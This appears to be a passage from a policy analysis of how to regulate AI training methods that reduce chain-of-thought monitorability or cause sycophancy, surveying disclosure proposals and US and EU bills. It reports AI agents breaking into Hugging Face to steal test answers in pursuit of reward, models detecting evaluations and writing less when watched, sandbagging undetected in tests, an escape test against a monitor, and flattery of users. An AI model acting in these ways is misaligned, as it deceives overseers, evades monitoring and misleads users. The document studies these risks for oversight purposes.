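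That figure leaves out the many runs in which the model refused to try, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### A faster decline with no immediate drop

A new architecture could pass even a careful comparison with the original model. Some safety researchers worry that the first looped model might be as easy to monitor as an ordinary one, but that monitoring would get harder more quickly with its successors than it would have with later ordinary models.

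Suppose a problem's difficulty is measured by how long a skilled person would need to solve it. In this invented example, ordinary models and the first looped model can both solve six-minute problems without writing anything down. That limit then doubles every year for ordinary models and every six months for looped ones, so the limits are 12 and 24 minutes after one year, 24 and 96 after two, and 48 and 384 after three. A reviewer who tests the first looped model finds no difference, because the difference appears only in later models.

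Rough measurements would prolong the wait for clear evidence. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon of Astra, OpenAI's disputed model, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is wider, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solves almost all the test tasks. With estimates this imprecise, reviewers would struggle to tell 24 minutes from 96, and clear evidence might take three years.

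Astra is an exception to this pattern because its change was large and showed up immediately. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's mathematics tests, Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had reached about six minutes at most. Forecasts based on data up to April 2026 had predicted that models would reach more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A reviewer would have noticed such a jump before release, but couldn't have learned from one model whether its successors will also improve faster.

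*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also found that Astra did much better on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of references from one item to the next. Extra depth would have this effect, but the result isn't proof of extra depth, since a model that was better in general might also do well on such tasks.

### Misbehaviour nobody thought to test for

Readable reasoning can reveal misbehaviour that testers did not anticipate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their written reasoning helped investigators work out how the agents had stolen test answers and that they were pursuing a reward. An opinion column in Mint argues that this would have been harder to discover without that reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report from the think tank IAPS, says that OpenAI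 believes its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

If a training method makes a model's reasoning less informative, overseers are less likely to discover unexpected behavior by reading that reasoning, and ordinary tests don't measure this loss. A looped model could do as well as its predecessor on all of the regulator's sabotage tasks even if overseers had become much less likely to notice unexpected behavior.

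Reviewers could estimate part of this loss by planting flaws in models. One team would train a bad habit into a model, and a second team would try to find it without knowing what to look for. If the second team found 16 of 20 flaws in ordinary models but only 9 of 20 in looped ones, officials would have some measure of how well people notice unexpected flaws, though only flaws that somebody had thought of.

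Models also increasingly recognise tests. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, so adding more tests to the list may help less than it used to.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI released its model Astra after testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and it wrote down much less when told that someone was reading its reasoning. A review that requires evidence of a specific danger before refusing a model would also have allowed the release.

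### Flattery from training on user approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. The company began to withdraw it within days. In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

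Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. The update's scores on standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery among those that decided a release, and it released the update. OpenAI now tests for flattery before a release, but this doesn't help it catch other unexpected habits.

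*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

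That last result weakens the obvious safeguard, which is for a company to ask users whether an update is an improvement. The more the model flatters users, the more favourable their answers will be. The people harmed don't complain, because they don't know that a franker model would have advised them differently.

Even with a sound measure of harm, a trial could miss a small effect that adds up to serious harm across many users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Suppose that 1% of users make a bad personal decision in any given week and that a flattering update raises this to 1.01%. The update would then cause 50,000 more bad decisions a week. In a trial with 100,000 people in each group, the company would expect 1,000 bad decisions in one group and 1,010 in the other, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about 45. The company would need nearly 16 million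 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A company of OpenAI's size could run a trial that large, but it would also have to find out what users did after they closed the app.

An experiment on a pathogen has a tiny chance of doing enormous harm, whereas flattery by an AI model almost certainly does a small harm to each person affected. Case-by-case review fails for flattery because nobody measures that harm well enough to estimate the total.

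### How one company's step loosens the norm for all

The industry's norms on readable reasoning leave each company much freedom. Korbak and colleagues asked developers in 2025 to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a signatory. The Frontier Model Forum's later advice on architecture and on training chains of thought applies only when all else is equal. A company that finds a large enough performance gain can therefore depart from the norm without clearly breaking it.

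Once one company has done so, the others have less reason to hold back. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax some of its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. One condition is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But this considers only the risk that one company adds. After a rival has released a dangerous system, another similar one seems to add little, and every later company can make the same argument.

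The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the general pattern in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as an example. In an industry of five AI companies, the first might adopt a less readable design whatever the others do, the second once one company has, the third once two have, and so on. A permit for the first company would then lead all five to change, and a panel that counted only that company's model would record a fifth of the harm. If the second company would instead wait until two others had moved, the process would stop after the first. The same permit would therefore do five times as much harm in the first case as in the second, though the two industries look almost identical.

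A regulator with power over all five could in principle approve the first company and refuse the second, but that would be hard to defend if the two designs were the same. The regulator would also have no authority over developers abroad.

There isn't yet good evidence that Astra set off such a sequence. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. But those reports came close to Astra's release, probably too soon for imitation to explain them. Google also described Argon's reasoning as legible and found that, after adjusting for length, Argon was no better at controlling what it wrote than an earlier Gemini model. A shared cause, such as growing capability, explains a simultaneous decline in monitorability better than imitation does.

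Even so, people inside the industry are worried. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's first author, now works at OpenAI. The Stack reports that Astra's results left him "deeply worried by the trend" because chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute.

### A limit on the total loss

The simplest way to limit cumulative harm is to compare every new model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. If a regulator allowed a cumulative loss of 20%, detection in the earlier example could not fall below 72%. The first four changes would leave it at 73.3%, and officials would refuse the fifth because it would lower detection to 69.6%. They would need far more than 200 test cases to be confident about a result so close to the limit, but they could hardly miss a longer decline, since the gap from the original reaches 36 points by the tenth model.

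American air pollution law uses a similar device. In areas where the air is still clean, the Clean Air Act sets a maximum increase in certain pollutants above a baseline. New factories share that allowance, and a large one can't get a permit if it would use more than what is left. Officials don't have to show that any single factory would make people ill.

Sharing an allowance causes disputes. Whoever applies first uses it up, even if a later applicant has a much more valuable project. A regulator could reserve some of it, or let a company regain some by improving its monitor, which would reward research on oversight. With five companies, officials would also have to choose between a separate allowance for each and a common one. A common allowance limits the total harm but encourages every company to claim its part before the others do.

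The choice of reference model matters just as much. A regulator that started from Astra would accept all the decline up to September 2026, while one that started from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, might find OpenAI already over the limit. Officials would also need to use the same unchanged monitor throughout the comparison, because if the monitor improved as fast as the models' reasoning became less informative, detection would stay level and hide the change. Detection by the best current monitor is still worth reporting, because it is closer to what overseers would catch in practice.

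A cap works even when nobody knows which training method caused the decline, but it requires a number to cap. For harms that nobody has specified, the regulator needs a proxy. One useful proxy is opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to measure how long a model can compute without readable steps. Capping it limits the room for every kind of hidden planning. For flattery, a reasonable proxy is the rate at which a model endorses conduct that people condemn, which Cheng and colleagues used.

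### Redwood's proposal for regular reports

No one can add up the measurements until someone publishes them. The regular reports that Redwood Research proposed in September 2026 would include many of these measurements.

A company would report the greatest depth among its near-frontier models that see more than trivial use, and the depth of the models its staff use most. It would also publish its method for measuring depth and apply it to openly available models, so that outsiders could check whether the method gave flattering results. Outside experts would see the unredacted evidence on monitorability, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out only trade secrets.

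The proposed comparison between a model's progress without written reasoning and its overall progress would help separate the effect of a new method from ordinary improvement. Suppose that, in the past, each point gained on an overall capability index came with half a point on an index of unwritten reasoning. A new architecture that adds 10 points overall should then add about 5 on the unwritten index. If it adds 9, the extra 4 points would be a warning about the architecture.

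Comparing a method with the ordinary trend would identify an unusual method, but not a problem with the trend itself. If every generation of models becomes 5% harder to monitor for ordinary reasons, none departs from the trend, so the comparison never triggers a warning. A regulator would also need to compare models with the fixed reference.

A less technical part of the proposal may do more to address a decline that starts slowly. Redwood Research wants companies to reveal roughly what share of their research computing power and how many researchers they devote to architectures that could hide reasoning. Outsiders could then see a company committing to such a design before any test showed the design was harmful.

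### The disclosure indicators and the audit of three companies

Davies and Bearman propose a broader set of disclosures. They say monitoring depends on five conditions: the model's reasoning must exist and be necessary for hard tasks, people must be able to read it, it must reflect what the model is doing, a monitor must be able to use it to catch harm, and it must reveal more than the model's actions do. They scored 21 candidate measures and chose at least one for each condition. The July 2026 version of the proposal, by Davies and Guest, had four indicators and treated outside access as a separate requirement. After Astra, the November version made outside access the first of five indicators and expanded that indicator to include details of the architecture.

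The audit covered what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three received the same mark on every indicator.

| Indicator | What a company would disclose | Mark for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average readability of the reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial |
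| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text reflects the model's real reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the actions | Full |

A model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer in different ways, so checking its faithfulness takes several tests. A tester can add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning includes it. If it doesn't, the model may have made up its justification afterwards. Altering part of the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on that part. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning can expose a hidden code, because a model that relied on the exact words will do worse.

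Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set of indicators is feasible, since at least one company has reported on each. This is a little optimistic, because companies have reported only partially on four of the five. They also define and test the same property differently, so even full reports might not be comparable.

The report lets companies choose the test, partly because developers would train for any single benchmark the regulator named. But if a company changes its test with every model, its results can't be compared over time to reveal a cumulative loss. A better rule would require one unchanged test and let companies add newer ones.

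For a regulator of training methods, the bigger gap is that the indicators mostly measure whether monitoring has become worse, not why. Training pressure on the chain of thought is the best-documented cause of misleading reasoning, yet disclosing it scored only 12 out of 25. Davies and Bearman consider this disclosure too commercially sensitive and impossible for outsiders to verify. An embedded evaluator could verify much of it by checking what the scoring procedure receives during training, so the low score supports inspection more than it supports leaving the cause out.

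Reporting doesn't stop companies from going ahead, either. OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability and released the model despite considerable criticism. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. Reports would still let companies see whether their rivals are following a norm, which matters if each is willing to accept the burden only when the others do. According to the Russian business site Inc., AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards that cover monitoring, which could make the reports easier to compare.

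### Reviewing a whole class and shifting the burden of proof

A panel could also review a class of methods before considering any individual application. For looped models, it would estimate the harm if all the leading developers used them for several years, including the effect on rivals and a range of rates at which unwritten reasoning might grow. Each later application would start with its share of the total estimated harm, so a company couldn't win approval merely by showing that its own model makes little difference.

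Class review suits flattery well. A panel on training with user ratings could combine data from several companies and look for effects on users over months, which no team preparing a release has time to do. It might then set rules for every company that uses such ratings, limiting the ratings' weight in the reward and requiring tests for flattery. But a class review relies on forecasts, and the failed predictions about unwritten reasoning show how wrong those can be, so the panel would have to repeat the review often.

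The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. In the example of ten approvals, if officials had to prove a loss, they would fail at the first application, because a 4.5-point fall is within the margin of error. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind would put the burden on the developer. In their September 2026 essay, as Davies and Bearman summarise it, they argue that a company that moves away from written reasoning should have to show that monitorability has not suffered.

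A developer could meet this demand with enough testing. If the new model is as easy to monitor as the old one, about 2,800 test cases for each would give an 80% chance of showing that detection has fallen by no more than 2 percentage points. That is practical when software runs the tests. But if each model is compared only with the previous one, a loss of up to 2 points each time could add up to 20 points over ten models. Shifting the burden of proof therefore works best when the developer has to compare its model with the fixed reference.

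Case-by-case review works less well for harms that nobody has specified. No company can prove that a model is free of misbehaviour that nobody has imagined. If officials demanded that proof, they would refuse every request. They would instead have to accept indirect evidence, such as a shallow architecture or good results in tests with deliberately planted flaws, and tell developers in advance how much would be enough.

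### Would a ban do better?

A ban on loops would spare officials from waiting three years to find out whether looped models deteriorate faster, and from having to say in advance what those models might do wrong. No company could claim that its own step was too small to matter. If the ban covered the developers whose behaviour the others watch, it would also be firmer than a norm that applies only when all else is equal.

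A ban on loops is limited because it addresses only one cause. If loops accounted for three of the ten losses in the example, banning them would leave detection at 0.95⁷ of its original level, or about 70% instead of 60%. If they accounted for seven, it would leave about 86%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. All three leading companies have reported signs of declining monitorability, but Davies and Bearman note that no developer has confirmed using an architecture that reasons in internal numbers. If most of the decline comes from more capable models and ordinary reinforcement learning, a ban on loops will miss it, but a cap on the total loss will still cover it.

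Flattery is even harder to ban. A rule against using thumbs-up ratings as a reward would have removed one cause of the April 2025 episode. But *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that human raters, and the models trained to imitate them, sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Companies could therefore obey the rule and get much the same result from paid raters. Banning all training on human approval would prevent this, but it would also forbid one of the main ways developers make models helpful.

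A ban's strongest advantage over a cap may be that it depends less on tests. If models learn to behave differently under evaluation, measured detection could stay above 72% while real detection falls well below that. Under a ban, an inspector can count the loops in a design even if the finished model can tell when it is being tested.

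## Laws and proposals that combine a ban with review

Almost everyone drafting AI law has combined bans with review. The EU's AI Act forbids some uses of AI and sets conditions for others. Several proposals in the US Congress would forbid an activity until an agency permits it, and others would let officials block individual models. Of these, only the EU's Act was law in early December 2026.

### A ban for the worst class and permits for the rest

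The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It forbids selling or using AI for listed practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act allows high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or marking exams, but the developer must control the risks, keep detailed records and show before sale that its system complies. In most cases the developer assesses compliance itself.

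Even the ban includes case-by-case review. Police may not use live facial recognition to identify people in public places, but national law can make exceptions, for example to find a kidnapped child or prevent a terrorist attack. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, supports regulating AI according to risk, but argued in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the Act don't do this. He objects that the Act lacks a risk-benefit analysis, because it focuses on the harm a system might do and largely ignores what people would lose without the system. He also objects that legislators assigned whole areas of use to a risk tier instead of classifying systems case by case. Software that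 ranks applicants for a café's summer job is in the same tier as software that a large employer uses for every vacancy.

The Act is a little more flexible than this suggests. A developer can avoid the high-risk tier by documenting that its system does only a narrow task and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The European Commission also has to consider benefits when it adds a use to the list. Ebers himself thinks officials can correct much of the problem through guidelines, standards and amendments. For training methods, the lack of a risk-benefit analysis would be a more serious fault than the fixed list. A fixed list is at least easy to apply, but reviewers who ignore benefits cannot consider whether a safer method would work nearly as well.

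The Act hardly restricts training methods. It largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and it doesn't forbid loops or the grading of written reasoning. Its rules for general-purpose models come closer to regulating training. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Belfield's proposed trigger, poses a systemic risk, although the developer can contest this with the Commission. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, and document how it trained the model and what it designed the model to optimise. Officials can request these documents and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. They could discover that a company had rewarded a model for how its reasoning looked, but to order a restriction or withdrawal they would still have to show that the model itself was too risky.

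The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is far stricter. Their summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The term usually means AI far beyond human ability, but under the summary's definition a system that merely equalled people would be illegal, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify.

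The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. A ban on systems able to deceive might well cover Astra, which could underperform in tests without being detected. According to the summary, a new federal agency would also supervise the removal of some dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. For those capabilities, a company might be able to repair its model instead of losing it.

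For other advanced AI, the bill would create a permit system. Companies would submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Advanced development would stop until the agency was running and had set its rules. Opponents of AI in Congress could prolong this pause by refusing to fund the agency, and a president who wanted to end the pause could rush out weak rules. Its length would therefore depend partly on politics, not just on whether anyone had learned to make AI safe.

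People who tried to evade the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

### A ban until safeguards exist

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act comes closest to banning a training method, because it concerns who or what runs the process. According to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban models that, without human direction, alter their main goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down. Both bans would last until the government set up safeguards and an agency gave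 its approval.

The requirement for federal safeguards makes the ban a moratorium. Once the safeguards existed, a company would still need approval, so the moratorium would turn into graded review with refusal as the default. This is softer than Bengio's call to ban fully autonomous self-improvement, because his ban had no stated end.

The bill's effect would depend on how it defined self-improvement. A broad definition would halt normal work at every leading company as soon as the ban took effect, while one limited to fully autonomous self-improvement might have no immediate effect.

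The new agency would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report directly to the agency, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic have no regulator to report to. Employees who disabled safeguards, shutdown controls or logging would face criminal penalties. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, although no insurer could cover the worst case, as is also true for pathogens.

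Khanna announced the bill in late September 2026. He said he had based it on talks with safety organisations, including METR, and not on what AI executives asked for.

### Review with the power to block

A second group of proposals relies on officials who can stop a particular model. These proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear, because each puts the burden of proof on a different party.

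Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would test the models. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December 2026, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

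Under Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, a company could release a model if the government's review ran late, whereas under the MONITOR Act it would have to wait. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training before release. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable cyberattacks or help someone make weapons. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but it could release the model if the government missed its deadline. If companies submitted 20 models a year and the agency finished only 12 reviews on time, the other eight could be released without a completed review.

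Anthropic's draft bill, a confidential document that Politico published in October 2026, put the heaviest burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

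The phrase resembles one in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill as introduced would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Whether a model is allowed can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that, after testing a looped model, officials estimate a 10% chance that it could sabotage its developer's safety research without anyone noticing. The developer would probably fail to show that the model was safe. But an official would also fail to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, since the sabotage is unlikely and any disaster might be years away. On the same evidence, the model could therefore be blocked under a strict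 licensing law and allowed under Anthropic's draft. A standard of imminence is especially unsuitable for methods that make models harder to monitor, because the harm builds up slowly and overseers may not foresee it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have the government do much more of the work. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

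The draft would give the government more control over training than the MONITOR Act would. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, make companies limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and could in effect ban fully automated AI research without Congress having to define it. Officials could then adjust the rule as research changes, but the dispute over definitions would move to CAISI, where companies would lobby over what counts as meaningful oversight.

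*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers that officials could use against a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If developers release a model every three or four months, they would release four to six models in that time.

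Trahan has been revising the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her version has no binding federal safety standards but would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. An audit wouldn't stop a company from automating its research, but it could give officials the records needed to enforce any later limit.

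Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it may not cover incidents like the one that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

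Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes licensing AI companies instead of individual models. Her framework, which is not yet a bill, would require companies to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The threat of losing a charter might make companies more careful in general. Renewal every ten years is far too infrequent for reviewing individual training methods, although the framework would also require approval before the release of high-risk systems.

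### A delay in place of a ban

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a pause on AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He proposes a waiting period for recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a much more capable model could not use it to advance the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give researchers time to study each model before it was used to help build another.

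The wait is one of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to adopt. Companies would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, accept mandatory tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that authorities could halt training or deployment if a model reached a set level of capability without corresponding safety and security. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power but would let an agency set them.

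Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on its own models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

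A simple calculation makes this clearer. If the old model lets a company do research at speed *s*(old) and the new one at speed *s*(new), a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

*w* × (1 − *s*(old) / *s*(new))

as long as the research takes longer than the wait. Suppose that the old model doubles the speed of unaided staff and the new one multiplies it by 2.4. A 60-day wait then costs only 10 days. If the new model multiplies the speed by 6, the same wait costs 40 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when a new model is a large improvement, which is when researchers most need time to study it. It does little against a long series of small improvements.

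Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposed wait would gain far less time than that. Their figures depend on one model of how AI progress speeds up, but the reason the effect is small would apply under most assumptions.

Other critics want much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Since the US lead over China is much shorter, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about the 14-day trial. He supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that self-improvement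 might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Even if every day of waiting were a day of real delay, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

A waiting period also doesn't forbid anything permanently. Once it ends, on day 61 or 91, a company could let the new model run all of its research unless officials had extended the wait or blocked the model on other grounds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a related objection from Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI. Amodei opposes full self-improvement, but Yoon thinks his policies would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line".

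Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two of the researchers who developed Redwood's measure of opaque serial depth, argue against regulating models case by case. According to Common Dreams, they say that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, and they fear that companies would carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on officials to judge each model, but a weaker one to the wait itself, which applies automatically to large advances. Officials would still have to decide which advances are large and whether to extend the wait.

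Some people in the industry think the plan gives officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that Amodei had not said who would keep it honest. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which would protect small firms but not those trying to catch up with the frontier. He would also let states pass stricter laws and let injured people sue, so other checks would remain if companies captured the federal regulator.

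Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, suspects that Anthropic wants weak rules. He agrees with much of the essay, but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was its own October draft, which did none of what Amodei now recommends. The draft is good evidence of what the company lobbied for that month, and its current position should become clearer when it has to support or oppose a strong bill. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz likes most of the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. He points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with California law while keeping a separate policy, so a required risk report might reveal little about what a company does.

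### The White House accord

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord that contains no bans. AP reports that it allows for future regulation but mainly calls for voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has called the agreement "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

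Schiff replied that there was too much profit at stake and "too much of a collective action problem". His point applies well to what companies give up by keeping models' reasoning readable. The accord could still help by giving auditors routine access to the companies. But an auditor who found a dangerous training method could only report it, and the company could legally keep using it.

### Status and prospects

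| Scheme and status in early December 2026 | What it forbids | Who decides, and on what evidence | How a company gains or loses permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: law | Listed harmful uses | Legislators chose the list; officials check documents and tests | Most high-risk developers assess themselves; officials can order a withdrawal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: introduced | Superintelligence; advanced development during the pause | A new agency, from development plans and monitoring | Plan before development, approval before release |
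| Human Control Over AI Act: announced | Self-improving models until safeguards exist | A new agency, from audits inside companies | Licences for training and deployment |
| MONITOR Act: introduced | Release without approval | A Commerce Department regulator, from independent tests | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft | Models that fail federal standards | The Commerce Department, from its own evaluators' tests | Meet the standards; the secretary can block a model |
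| FRONTIER Act: introduced, under revision | No fixed class | The Commerce Department, from independent assessments | No licence; officials can block a dangerous model |
| American AI Security Act: in committee | Release before a security review | The National Security Agency, from tests and training information | Follow its recommendations, or wait for its deadline to pass |
| Anthropic's draft: leaked, under revision | Nothing in advance | A court, from the government's proof of imminent catastrophe | No permission needed; a court can block a model |
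| Amodei's waiting period: proposal | Using a much more capable model to advance its successors for 60 to 90 days | A qualified agency can extend the wait | Permission comes with time |
| White House accord: signed, voluntary | Nothing | Companies and their auditors | No permission needed |

Any of the American bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who support most of the bills, will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

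The law firm Crowell & Moring also calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A milder bill such as the FRONTIER Act may therefore have better prospects than a ban, though the SAFE AI draft had a Republican backer in early December and the revised FRONTIER Act did not.

### How free-speech law may treat licences and bans

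Any of these proposals that became US law would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval process for models because a model's weights are probably not speech. No court has settled whether weights are speech, and the answer affects licences and bans differently.

Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that block speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system. It held that a censor must decide quickly, must go to court to stop a film, and must bear the burden of proving that the film isn't protected speech. If releasing a model counted as speech, the MONITOR Act's ban on release without approval might need similar safeguards. Gottheimer's bill already has a deadline, and Anthropic's draft requires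 the government to prove its case in court. Safety advocates dislike such features in a licensing law, but these features would best protect it from a prior restraint challenge.

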